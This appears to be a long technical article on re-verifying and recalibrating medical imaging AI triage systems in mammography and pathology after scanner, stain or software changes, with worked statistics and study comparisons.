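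Independent evidence for ATMON is hard to find. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM, the study Vara cites as its evidence base, tested double reading with AI support, not autonomous triage. The study's full German title includes "live monitoring", but the University of Lübeck describes the study's aim as evaluating cancer detection rates. Byng (2022), *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice*, used live monitoring at six German screening units to compare detection and recall rates with and without the AI, but did not test whether the monitor catches faults.

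A notified body, an organisation that certifies medical devices in the EU, assessed the product, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which one. The outlet also found inconsistent figures in Vara's documents for its share of the German programme and the number of screenings it handles. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems, but that requirement applies to medical devices only from August 2028.

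An outside group could test ATMON by replaying past examinations from a site whose equipment changed, or by adding known shifts to the scores. The group would then report how long ATMON took to stop automatic clearing, how many women with cancer the AI cleared in the meantime, and how often ATMON stopped automatic clearing at a site without cause.

Returning to human reading protects only the women screened afterwards. The policy must also assign someone to re-read the examinations that the AI cleared between the change and the alarm. At the X-ray unit with 332 examinations a month, a one-month delay would leave about 200 to re-read, starting from the date of the change in the change log.

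## Re-verifying the policy after a change

Monitoring finds a fault only after the AI has handled real patients. Hospitals know about many changes in advance, because someone has to order the scanner, install the software or open the new batch of stain. They can then test the policy before the change affects any patient.

In laboratories, validation establishes that a system suits its use, and verification confirms that a site still obtains the established performance. Verification after a change requires a reference set, which is a fixed collection of cases with known answers that the hospital keeps for testing. It also requires pass limits written down before anyone sees the results.

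### The procedure, step by step

1. **Classify the change.** Staff record what is changing, on which devices and from which case onwards. Where possible they change one thing at a time, because a laboratory that replaces its scanner and its stain in the same week can't tell which of them moved the scores.
2. **Suspend automatic clearing.** From the first affected case, humans read everything from the changed device. Devices that haven't changed can carry on as before.
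3. **Run the reference set.** The AI scores the cases under the old and the new conditions, with the same thresholds.
4. **Compare the results with the limits.** The limits cover lost flags, diseased cases that the AI now clears, and no-calls.
5. **Run the AI silently on live cases.** The AI scores each new case, but nobody acts on the result and humans read every case as usual.
6. **Release, restrict or roll back.** Automatic clearing resumes only if the system has passed both tests.

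A silent run can reveal faults that a reference set can't, such as lost messages, wrong header data or a different mix of patients. A silent run showed Kelly and colleagues, within about two weeks, that the AI was recalling too many women in London. If a service expects a no-call rate of 25%, it can measure the rate to within about 2.7 percentage points from 1,000 live cases. A silent run can't measure missed disease quickly, so the service has to measure that on the reference set first.

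A restriction might let the AI keep flagging cases but clear none, or clear only cases from the old scanner. An AI version is easy to roll back if the manufacturer still supports the old one. A stain is harder to roll back because the old batch runs out. Until the test is over, the laboratory should keep some of the old batch in reserve and the old scanner running. If the laboratory cannot roll back, humans read every case while the manufacturer recalibrates the thresholds or corrects the images.

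An example from Geneva University Hospitals, which scans more than 230,000 slides a year, shows why the limits have to be set first. In *A Guide for the Deployment, Validation, and Accreditation of Clinical Digital Pathology*, Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) describe how the hospital introduced HPyloriDet, its own software for finding the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* on stained biopsies. Among other criteria, slides scanned on both of the laboratory's scanner models had to lead to the same diagnosis, and pathologists had to rate their confidence in the results at least 2.7 out of 3.

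The laboratory tried the software on routine cases and told pathologists that it was not yet validated. Confidence averaged 2.5. It rose to 2.6 after the team added quality control software, and to 2.93 after they retrained the model. Without a written limit, the team could easily have decided that 2.6 was close enough.

One of the Geneva criteria required the software to find the bacterium on every positive slide, excluding slides with known problems such as blur. That exclusion is acceptable when a pathologist reads every slide, as in Geneva, but it would not suit a triage system that clears cases. Such a system has to return a no-call on those slides, and the test has to confirm that it does.

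### Matching the test to the change

A good test changes one thing and holds everything else constant.

| Change | Test in pathology | Test in mammography |
|---|---|---|
| AI version | Run both versions on the same stored images | Run both versions on the same stored images |
| Acquisition software | Scan the same slides before and after the upgrade | Process stored raw images with both software versions, or compare examinations before and after |
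| New scanner or X-ray unit | Scan the same slides on both scanners | Compare examinations from the old and new units over the same months |
| Stain reagent or protocol | Cut neighbouring sections, stain them both ways and scan them on one scanner | Does not apply |

A new AI version is the easiest change to test. The hospital should run the same test for updates to software that checks image quality or chooses which tiles to analyse.

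Rescanning a slide keeps the tissue, section thickness and stain the same, so any difference in score comes from the scanners or from ordinary variation between scans. The laboratory can measure that variation by scanning the slides twice on the old device. If 2% of outcomes differ between those two scans and 5% differ between the old scanner and the new one, the new scanner accounts for only part of the 5%. All the scans should take place within a few days of each other, because stained slides fade. Comparing a new scan with an image from five years ago would mix the effects of the scanner and of fading.

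The laboratory can't test a new stain on a slide that already carries the old one, so it has to cut fresh sections from the same tissue block. These differ slightly in thickness and content. The laboratory can therefore use three neighbouring sections, with the old stain on the two outer ones and the new stain on the middle one. Differences in outcome between the outer two show how much the cutting alone contributes to the differences between stains.

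This test uses up tissue. Cutting 25 sections, each 4 micrometres thick, removes a patch of cancer 0.1 mm deep, and the patient may need the block for later tests. Large surgical specimens last longer than biopsies, but a laboratory that uses the AI on biopsies needs to include some in the test.

### Mammograms cannot be repeated

Hospitals can't X-ray women twice just to compare two machines, because the second exposure would add radiation and discomfort without benefiting the woman. Instead, hospitals usually compare examinations from before and after the change. The mix of women examined may also change, so it helps to have a comparison unit that did not get the upgrade.

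Suppose the flag rate rises from 11% to 14% on the upgraded unit and from 11% to 12% on the other. The estimated effect of the upgrade is then about 2 points. With 1,000 examinations per unit in each period, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side, so the true effect could be zero or 6 points. Each group of 1,000 would include fewer than ten cancers, too few to measure sensitivity.

A much better test is possible if the site has kept the raw data from past examinations, including known cancers. The manufacturer can then process the same exposures with the old and the new software, which gives true pairs, as rescanning does for slides. This tests only the image processing, so a change to the detector or the dose would need a separate check.

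A test set of old mammograms works well for testing a new AI version but not a new X-ray unit, since none of the images came from that unit. The UK's breast screening programme has such sets in PERFORMS, a quality assurance scheme that tests human readers every year on difficult cases. Researchers ran two consecutive versions of the commercial AI Lunit Insight MMG on ten PERFORMS sets totalling 600 cases. More than 1,200 human readers had read the same sets between 2012 and 2023.

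The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version, 88.2% for the new one and 79.0% for the human readers. The new version's sensitivity was 88.7%, against 83.2% for the human readers. Because the correct answers for the test sets are already known, a programme can get such results in days. The sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have made the human readers recall more women than usual.

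The two versions did not differ significantly in AUC or sensitivity. That is reassuring about average performance, but it doesn't show that a site can swap one version for the other and keep the same threshold. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, 11 screen-detected cancers dropped out of the highest-risk group even though the AUC rose. A site therefore has to compare the outcomes case by case.

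### A paired comparison with numbers

Suppose a laboratory scans 300 diseased slides, one per patient, on both its old and new scanners. The AI flags 12 slides on the old scanner but not on the new one, and 3 on the new scanner but not on the old one. It flags each of the other 285 slides on both scanners or on neither.

If the scanners were equivalent, each of the 15 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is

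2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.035

where the four numbers in brackets count the ways to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 flips in one direction. This is the exact McNemar test, and a *p*-value of 0.035 suggests that the new scanner really does lose flags.

The size of the loss matters more. With *b* flips one way, *c* the other way and *n* slides, the net loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, here 9/300 or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is

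√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(15 − 81/300) / 300 = 1.28 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

A non-inferiority test compares this interval with a margin, the largest loss that the hospital decided in advance to accept. The new scanner passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 5 points it fails, because the true loss could be as high as 5.5. The true loss may still be below 5 points, but the test hasn't ruled out a larger one.

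A non-significant difference would not have shown that the scanner was acceptable, because a small enough test will hardly ever find a significant difference, however bad the scanner is. Suppose the laboratory had used only 60 diseased slides, of which 4 lost their flag and 1 gained one. The difference is not significant (*p* = 0.375), but the net loss is 5 percentage points, and the confidence interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12.

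Conversely, a scanner can pass despite a statistically significant loss. If 60 of 3,000 slides lost their flag and 20 gained one, the *p*-value would be far below 0.001, but the loss would be 1.3 percentage points and at most about 1.9.

*Digital Pathology*, a review, gives an example of judging a change by the interval around the estimated difference. In the study that supported US authorisation of digital slides for diagnosis, pathologists disagreed with the original diagnosis in 4.9% of cases on screen and 4.6% on glass. The estimated difference in major disagreements was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.01, so the study ruled out an increase of much more than one point.

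Pairing also greatly reduces the number of slides needed. Suppose 5% of diseased slides change result on the new scanner, in equal numbers each way, so there is no net loss. Testing about 157 diseased slides on both scanners would give the new one an 80% chance of passing a 5-point margin. Comparing different patients on each scanner would take about 565 diseased slides per scanner, assuming a sensitivity of 90%. A 2-point margin would require about 980 diseased slides even with pairing.

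### Why no-calls need their own limit

The comparison above covers only whether the AI flagged a slide. The table below shows possible results for the same 300 diseased slides with all three outcomes included.

| Old scanner | Flagged on new | No-call on new | Cleared on new | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 228 | 10 | 2 | 240 |
| No-call | 3 | 45 | 6 | 54 |
| Cleared | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 231 | 56 | 13 | 300 |

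Ten of the 12 slides that lost their flag became no-calls, so a human would still read them. The more dangerous changes are the 6 from no-call to cleared, which the first comparison missed because the AI had not flagged those slides on either scanner. The number of diseased slides that the AI clears more than doubled, from 6 to 13, while the number of no-calls rose only from 54 to 56.

The policy therefore needs a separate margin for diseased cases that the AI newly clears. In this table, the AI newly cleared 8 diseased slides and stopped clearing 1, a net rise of 2.3 points with an upper limit of 4.3. This rise would pass under a 5-point margin. When no human reads the cleared cases, the margin should be much smaller, perhaps 1 point.

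Healthy cases that flip from cleared to no-call add reading time. If a new scanner causes this in 5% of healthy cases, a laboratory with 900 healthy cases a week has 45 more to read, so the policy needs a limit on these flips too.

The total flip rate needs a limit as well. If 20 diseased slides lose their flag and 20 others gain one, the net loss is zero, but 40 of the 300 patients get a different outcome depending on which scanner the laboratory used. The new scanner should have to stay within every limit. This makes a good scanner more likely to fail by chance, without making it easier for a bad one to pass. The risk of failing a good scanner is another reason to use a larger set.

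### Whether 60 cases are enough

Laboratories already have a common practice for checking whole-slide imaging, in which pathologists read scanned slides on a screen instead of glass slides under a microscope. According to *Digital pathology structure and deployment in Veneto*, the College of American Pathologists recommends testing at least 60 cases for each use, covering the range and complexity of the specimens. The same pathologist reads each case both ways, with a break in between, and the goal is 95% agreement between the two readings.

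Sixty cases give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If 57 agree (95%), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 86% to 99%. Some of the disagreement is also unrelated to the scanner. Pantanowitz (2014), in *Validation of Whole Slide Imaging in Pathology*, lists training, case difficulty and variation between observers among the factors that influence the result.

The practice was meant to check whether pathologists can work from the scanned images. Pathologists adjust to a change in colour or contrast, while an AI's threshold stays fixed. In Aberdeen, human readers did as well after the software upgrade as before it, but the AI's recall rate roughly tripled. A laboratory could therefore easily pass the 60-case test with AI thresholds that no longer work.

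Applying the same numbers to the AI's own outcomes would be better but still not enough. In the earlier invented example, a new scanner lowered every score by half a standard deviation. With 30 diseased and 30 healthy slides, about 9 outcomes would change. Agreement would be about 85%, so the test would probably catch the shift.

But a 95% agreement rule allows any 3 of the 60 outcomes to change. The AI could newly clear 3 diseased slides, which is 10% of the diseased slides, and still pass. The rule counts that the same as 3 healthy slides becoming no-calls. With 300 diseased slides, the half-unit fall would remove the flag from about 45 and move about 13 to cleared, which is enough to judge each kind of error separately.

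Small sets are more useful when staff compare scores. Suppose the difference in score between two scans of a slide typically varies by 0.3 from slide to slide. Sixty slides then measure the average shift to within about 0.08, so a fall of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Staff can therefore use sixty slides scanned twice to show that the scores have moved, but not that the error rates are still acceptable.

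In Geneva, staff check four slides per scanner model every quarter and after events such as a scanner software update. If a change flipped 5% of outcomes, a four-slide check would show no flip 81% of the time. Comparing the four slides' scores would catch a large shift but could miss a small one. The laboratory also tracks slide quality and the distribution of scores automatically.

### Building and replacing the reference set

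A reference set for triage needs many more diseased cases than a random sample would contain, and it should include the cases that are hardest to judge from scanned slides. *Digital Pathology* cites a pooled analysis of 10,410 samples that compared diagnoses made from glass slides with those made on screen. Of the disagreements, 57% concerned abnormal nuclei or the grading of abnormal tissue, and 16% concerned small objects such as bacteria and dividing cells.

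Cases with scores just above or below a threshold are the most likely to flip, so adding extra ones makes the test more sensitive. It also inflates the flip rate, so staff have to weight the results to estimate what will happen in routine work. The set should include some cases that the AI should decline, such as blurred slides and tissue from the wrong organ, to confirm that it still does. The correct diagnoses should come from biopsies, follow-up or expert readers who haven't seen the AI's result.

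The set goes out of date as patients and equipment change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), a review, notes that the health data behind a medical AI device are likely to change over time, which may affect the device's performance. A set from five years ago can still show that a new AI version handles those old cases well, but it is little evidence of how that version handles images from a scanner the hospital bought last year.

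Repeated use also makes a reference set less reliable, because a developer who keeps adjusting the AI after failed tests may end up fitting it to those cases.

The testing scheme in Moscow carries this risk. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed the commercial product Celsus Mammography through several stages of testing.

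1. A radiologist checked its basic functions on 4 examinations, to avoid wasting time on unfinished software.
2. The AI scored 100 examinations, half of them with findings that needed follow-up. It had to reach an AUC of 0.81, the lower end of the range for radiologists.
3. The city ran it on live examinations and counted technical failures every month. The limit was 10% for examinations with no AI output, and another 10% for those in which the AI had analysed only some of the images.
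4. A radiologist reviewed a random sample of live results, at first 20 a month and later 80.

The developer updated the AI during two years and nine months of testing. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 and its sensitivity from 62% to 85%, while technical failures fell from an average of 9.0% to 1.0%. The compulsory health insurance system then adopted the AI.

Running the least demanding tests first makes sense, and no-calls need a separate limit like the one for missing output. But a 10% limit is generous. The AI received about 35,000 examinations a month in 2022, so it could have returned no output for 3,500 women a month without exceeding it.

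The 100-examination test is weaker evidence than the AUC suggests. With only 50 abnormal examinations, a sensitivity of 85% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers chose the threshold by Youden's J on the same examinations, and their procedure after a failed test was to update the AI and repeat the test. The set is also public, so a developer could tune a product to it. The test examinations came from three makes of X-ray equipment, while the live examinations came from ten. Two of the researchers work for the developer. Some of the improvement is probably real, but a sealed set would have shown how much.

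A hospital can keep its test set useful for longer by reserving one part for investigating problems and a sealed part for release decisions only. It should log every use and replace some cases each year. Before it removes old cases, it should run the current version of the AI on both the old and new sets. Otherwise it can't tell whether a later drop in sensitivity comes from the AI or from harder cases.

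### AEGIS, a fixed rule for releasing updates

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns the release decision into a written rule. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that the paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026, and describes AEGIS as a decision-support tool without authority to approve anything.

AEGIS tests each new version of the AI on a fixed "Golden" set that developers never use for training, and on each new batch of data, the "Drifting" set, which joins the training data afterwards. In a demonstration on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the first rule that applied determined the decision. The main rules were as follows.

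| Decision on the new version | Rule in the sepsis demonstration |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
| Conditional approval, with extra monitoring | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored measurements have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explainability |
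| Approve | None of the above |

Comparing each version with the first approved one prevents a slow decline. Suppose every update loses 1 point of sensitivity. If the hospital compared each version only with the one before, each would pass a 1.5-point limit, but the AI would have lost 5 points after five updates. Under the AEGIS rule, the second update would go to clinical review.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if, on new data, that version falls below its safety limit or does clearly worse than on the Golden set, or if more than 90% of the measurements in that data have shifted. AEGIS can approve a new version while the alarm is on for the old one, which is a reason to switch sooner. If AEGIS rejects the new version and the alarm goes off, neither version is safe to use, and a triage service has to return to full human reading.

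The sepsis demonstration ran for 11 rounds and produced all four decisions, but one of them contradicts the published rule. In one round, sensitivity was 70.2%, 2.1 points below the first version's 72.3%, and the new version went to clinical review. In the next round, sensitivity was 69.7%, a larger drop, yet AEGIS approved that version. The rules also don't cover a shift in 80% of the measurements, which is too large for conditional approval and too small for the alarm. Anyone who adopts such a system should test its rules on invented results before relying on them.

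A second demonstration, on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, shows how a fixed set can come to represent the wrong patients. The Golden set held 200 scans from patients who had already had treatment, while later training data came from patients before surgery. In round 11, the new version's outlines scored 0.931 for overlap with the experts' outlines on the incoming scans (1 is a perfect match), but only 0.707 on the Golden set. AEGIS rejected it because the released version had scored 0.742 on the Golden set. That was the right decision for a hospital that still scans treated patients, but perhaps not for one that now mostly scans patients before surgery.

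Afdideh and colleagues recommend non-inferiority tests with intervals when a set has fewer than about 500 cases, but in this demonstration they compared simple averages on 200 cases. They describe both demonstrations as proofs of concept with illustrative limits. They also created several of the sepsis shifts artificially.

The demonstrations also had no limit on no-calls. AEGIS keeps uncertain and out-of-distribution cases out of its data until experts resolve them, but a triage service would need some of those cases in its reference set to check that the AI still declines them.

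## Recalibrating thresholds and images

A scanner that fails its acceptance test may still be usable with the AI after recalibration, which adjusts a threshold or the mapping of scores to restore the intended operating point. Another option is to correct the images before they reach the AI, without changing the threshold or score mapping.

| Repair | Data needed | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
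|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Local cases with known answers, especially diseased ones | The intended sensitivity | Lost ability to rank cases |
| Realign the scores | A few hundred recent cases without diagnoses, plus stored reference scores | Every threshold at once, if the disease is as common as before | Lost ability to rank cases |
| Correct the image | A colour standard or a sample of local slides | Familiar colours, and sometimes better ranking | Detail that the scanner never recorded |

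### Why a new threshold may not be enough

In the earlier invented example, healthy patients score 0 on average, diseased patients score 3, and the system clears anyone below 1. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5, lowering the thresholds by 0.5 restores all error rates exactly.

Suppose a new stain lowers only the diseased patients' average score, from 3 to 2. The AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.921 because more diseased patients score below healthy ones.

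| | Old stain, threshold 1 | New stain, threshold 1 | New stain, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients cleared | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% |

Lowering the threshold to 0 brings missed disease back to its old level, but half the healthy patients now need a human read, up from 16%. No threshold restores both old rates, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the AI ranks cases. If that ranking has become too poor, as the lung cancer model's did when the laboratory stained its slides at a different time, the only remedy is better images or a retrained model.

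### MSIntuit's calibration on local slides

About 15% of bowel cancers have microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair that affects the choice of treatment. MSIntuit, a commercial tool from Owkin, checks ordinary stained slides for signs of it. The tool either rules out MSI or returns "undetermined", in which case the patient has the standard test.

Owkin's technical team calibrates MSIntuit at every new laboratory before use. It scores 30 local slides from patients known to have MSI and sets the threshold so that the tool misses exactly one, aiming for a sensitivity between 0.93 and 0.97. Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* on 600 consecutive patients from a French laboratory group, with every slide scanned on two scanners. They set a threshold for each scanner and measured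 the results on the remaining slides.

| | Ventana DP200 | Philips UFS |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.20202 | 0.20045 |
| MSI patients sent for the standard test | 81 of 83 (98%) | 82 of 86 (95%) |
| Other patients cleared | 208 of 454 (46%) | 218 of 468 (47%) |

The calibration held well, but the test was easy because one laboratory platform had prepared all the slides and the two thresholds were so close that either would probably have worked on both scanners. Even so, the reported agreement between scanners (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect) implies that about 9% of slides changed outcome. Repeated scans of 30 slides on one scanner gave the same kappa, so much of that change may be ordinary variation between scans.

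Thirty positive slides are also too few to keep sensitivity reliably within the target range. Saillard and colleagues chose the number after tests on internal data. But if the threshold is set at the second-lowest of 30 scores, a binomial calculation gives only about a 40% chance that the true sensitivity is between 93% and 97%, and an 18% chance that it is below 90%. A laboratory that allows one miss needs 46 positive slides to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%. Saillard and colleagues acknowledge that even 30 can be hard for a small centre to find. If 15% of bowel cancers are positive, finding 30 takes about 200 consecutive cases with known results.

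A developer could avoid local calibration by choosing a threshold cautious enough for every laboratory. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, tried this on 510 difficult biopsy slides from three laboratories. Pathologists had ordered an extra stain for every slide, and the AI advised against the stain only when its estimated probability of cancer was below 1%. It missed none of the 250 slides with cancer. Pathologists could have skipped the stain for 80.6% of benign slides in Norway, 71.2% in France and 52.3% in Switzerland.

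The downside of a cautious threshold therefore varied between laboratories. The French and Swiss slides went through the same scanner, so the difference between those two must have another cause. Blilie and colleagues suspect that some laboratories order the stain more readily than others. They also compared several thresholds on the same slides, so the perfect sensitivity needs to be confirmed on new slides.

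### Google's mammography study in the NHS

The study by Kelly and colleagues shows what happens when a service moves a threshold during live use, before it knows which women have cancer. In the retrospective phase, they ran Google's AI on past examinations from 115,973 women at five screening services. They set a separate operating point for each service using older examinations from other women, without changing the model. They aimed for the highest sensitivity that kept extra recalls and workload at a level the service could tolerate.

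When all cancers found within 39 months were counted, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. These sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers that emerged long after the examination.

The researchers also simulated the AI as the second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408, because the AI and the first reader disagreed more often than two humans had. Each arbitration reading took about as long as five ordinary ones, so total reading time fell by only 32.1%.

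That saving depends on the operating point. The AI recalled 6.5% of women in the retrospective phase. If it had recalled about 12% and every extra recall had gone to arbitration, the added work would have used up about a third of the time saved.

In the silent live phase, with 9,266 women at two of the services between November 2023 and February 2024, the AI initially recalled about 12% of women. This exceeded the researchers' limit of 2 percentage points above the first reader's recall rate. They had also required the predicted arbitration rate to stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers only. After about two weeks, they raised the threshold at both services.

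| Service and period | Women | AI recall | First reader's recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 1,358 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 points |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 1,862 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 points |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 2,320 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 points |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 3,726 | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 points |

Service 2 was still far outside the 2-point limit. Service 1 barely met it, and only because the human reader had also started to recall more women. The AI's rate was 2.9 points above the reader's earlier rate of 3.8%. Kelly and colleagues found that readers had also become more selective since 2016, especially at service 2.

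The equipment had also changed, and the AI recalled more women on the newer Hologic units than on the older ones. The researchers set thresholds by service, so at a service with both, a threshold high enough for the newer units could make the AI miss more cancers on the older ones. Kheiron's solution in Aberdeen was to set a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray software, which avoids that problem.

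The study can't show how many more cancers were missed because of the higher threshold, since both services together found only 73 cancers during the live phase, including those found before the adjustment. Kelly and colleagues expect a new operating point to compensate for moderate drift, but say that large changes in image acquisition may require retraining the model.

### Aligning scores without diagnoses

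A service that replaces an X-ray unit may need months to collect enough cancer cases to set a new threshold. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that needs no diagnoses. The team included researchers from Kheiron, the company whose tool de Vries and colleagues tested in Aberdeen. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, has three steps.

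1. The software records what share of cases falls below each possible score, both in a reference set from the old device and in recent cases from the new one.
2. It pairs the scores that have the same share of cases below them. If 90% of the old scores were below 0.30 and 90% of the new ones are below 0.45, a new score of 0.45 becomes 0.30.
3. It converts every later score from that device in the same way, drawing straight lines between the paired points.

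With a single threshold, alignment has the same effect as moving the threshold until the flag rate returns to its old value. With two, it corrects both the clearing and the flagging threshold. It also preserves the shape of the score distribution, which matters if the hospital reads the scores as probabilities. On one unfamiliar scanner, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies had grown from 0.13 to 0.29, and alignment reduced it to 0.14.

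The researchers trained a breast cancer model, set its threshold on Hologic images and tested it on three other makes of scanner. On the IMS Giotto scanner, alignment raised Youden's J from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, J hardly changed, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. In a simulated software update that sharpened the images, alignment used the previous two weeks of examinations, about 500 cases, and soon returned the model to its operating point.

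About 250 new cases were enough in these tests, and results were stable with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. A threshold far in the tail of the score distribution needs more cases, because if the AI flags only the top 1% of examinations, just five of 500 cases fall above the threshold.

Each device needs its own alignment, so that a change to one doesn't affect the others. Alignment keeps cases in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and can't restore any ranking accuracy that was lost. The method assumes that the disease is about as common in the new cases as in the reference set. If a hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to match. If it doesn't know why the scores moved, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can look for other causes.

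### Controlling sensitivity with a few labelled slides

Few pathology laboratories have hundreds of suitable slides from a new scanner. In *Robust sensitivity control in digital pathology via tile score distribution matching*, Pignet, Klein and colleagues (2025) at Owkin describe a method that needs 30 or fewer. One of their examples again concerns MSI. In the training data, a threshold of 0.45 gave their model a sensitivity of 90%. In an outside group of 602 patients, the same sensitivity required a threshold of 0.15. Keeping 0.45 would have cut sensitivity to 32% or about 20% (the paper gives both figures), although the AUC fell only from 0.947 to 0.898.

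Their model divides each slide into tiles, scores every tile, and combines the highest and lowest scores into one result. The new method aligns the tile scores instead of the slide scores, so a few slides provide many thousands of values. The laboratory must know what share of its calibration slides are positive. The software then reweights the training tiles to the same share before matching the two distributions, so that a difference in prevalence doesn't distort the match.

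With 30 slides, the tile method and MSIntuit's threshold rule both reached the target sensitivity on average, but the tile method's results varied less from one sample of slides to the next. Slide-level alignment fell short, unsurprisingly, since it was designed for hundreds of cases. With only five positive slides, the tile method came closer to the target than the threshold rule, particularly when the researchers added 20 negative slides, which MSIntuit's rule can't use.

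The method works only with this type of model. The proof that it preserves sensitivity also assumes that tiles from slides with the same diagnosis are independent, although tiles from one tumour resemble each other. A laboratory with thousands of tiles from five patients therefore still has data on only five patients.

Reaching the target sensitivity does not make the AI useful either. In one breast cancer collection, the model's AUC for HER2, a protein that guides treatment, was 0.604 even after calibration. If the scores were normally distributed, a sensitivity of 90% would mean flagging about 80% of HER2-negative patients.

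Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, tries to reduce the need for recalibration by choosing a more stable initial threshold. The usual approach takes the threshold with the fewest errors in the development data, even if a slightly different sample of patients would have led to a very different choice. Debeaupuis resamples whole patients 200 times, records how far the best threshold moves, and adds a penalty where a small move would sharply increase errors.

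In a test on lymph node slides, the threshold that made the fewest errors on the development patients was wrong for 12.2% of outside patients, while the penalised threshold was wrong for 9.6%. The standard errors were 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points, so the improvement in error rate is uncertain. Resampling the development patients changed 8.4% of decisions with the first threshold and 6.1% with the penalised one.

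Debeaupuis also insists on keeping the patients used to choose a threshold separate from those used to validate it. The published algorithm doesn't quite do this, because it picks the threshold by its error on the validation patients. The outside patients still provide a separate test. The method can't correct a change in the order of patients' scores. Debeaupuis says that would require retraining.

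### Correcting the colours

Stain normalisation changes a slide's colours to match a reference. A widely used version, named after Macenko, starts by converting each pixel's brightness *I*, on a scale from 0 to 255, into optical density:

OD = −log₁₀(*I*/255)

A pixel's optical density is proportional to the amount of stain, so doubling the stain in a pixel with a brightness of 128 lowers its brightness to 64 and raises its density from 0.30 to 0.60. The software estimates the colours of the two stains on the slide and calculates how much of each the pixel contains. It then rebuilds the pixel with the same amounts of stain in the reference colours. A newer alternative, the cycle-GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn to translate images between two laboratories' styles. It can correct more complex differences but may also alter the tissue structures in the image.

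Physical colour calibration corrects the scanner instead. Technicians scan a glass slide of coloured patches whose true colours a laboratory instrument has measured. Software compares the scanned colours with the true ones and creates a colour profile, which it applies to every later image from that scanner. *Color Management in Digital Pathology* (Revie, Shires and colleagues, 2014) described early test materials and methods for this.

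In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) compared these corrections. They trained a prostate cancer model on 3,651 biopsies from one scanner and tested it at three hospitals that used different scanner models. The table gives the AUC for detecting cancer.

| Hospital | No correction | Physical calibration | Macenko | Cycle-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
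| Karolinska, Stockholm | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Aarhus | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Stavanger | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.787 | 0.977 |

Physical calibration hardly changed the ranking in Stavanger, but it greatly increased sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The researchers had set the threshold on separate Karolinska slides, where sensitivity was 98.5%. In Stavanger, calibration raised sensitivity from 51.8% to 90.4%. This was still well below the Karolinska figure, so the laboratory would also need a new threshold.

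Macenko normalisation improved results at one hospital and made them much worse at another. The cycle-GAN performed well in Stavanger, where it had 368 training slides, and worse in Aarhus, where it had 30. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a correction that worked elsewhere is safe on its own slides.

Ji and colleagues applied each correction to the training images as well as the test images. They did not test what happens when a hospital adds colour calibration to an AI product that has already been trained, which would feed the AI colours unlike those it was trained on. Calibration also does not correct for differences in staining or section thickness. The calibration slide ages and scanners drift, and at two of the four laboratories the biopsies and the calibration slide were scanned more than a year apart. One of the researchers works for FFEI, which makes the slide. A later prostate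 AI protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, includes physical calibration among its planned exploratory analyses.

Normalisation can also change what the AI extracts from a slide. *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional methods measurably shifted the extracted features, even in foundation models built to tolerate stain differences, which suggests that these methods alter more than colour. It proposes a method trained to preserve both cell structure and the extracted features. In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026), normalisation left the main genetic findings about breast cancer stable, but the models grouped the image tiles very differently. A stable overall result therefore doesn't show that individual cases will keep the same outcomes.

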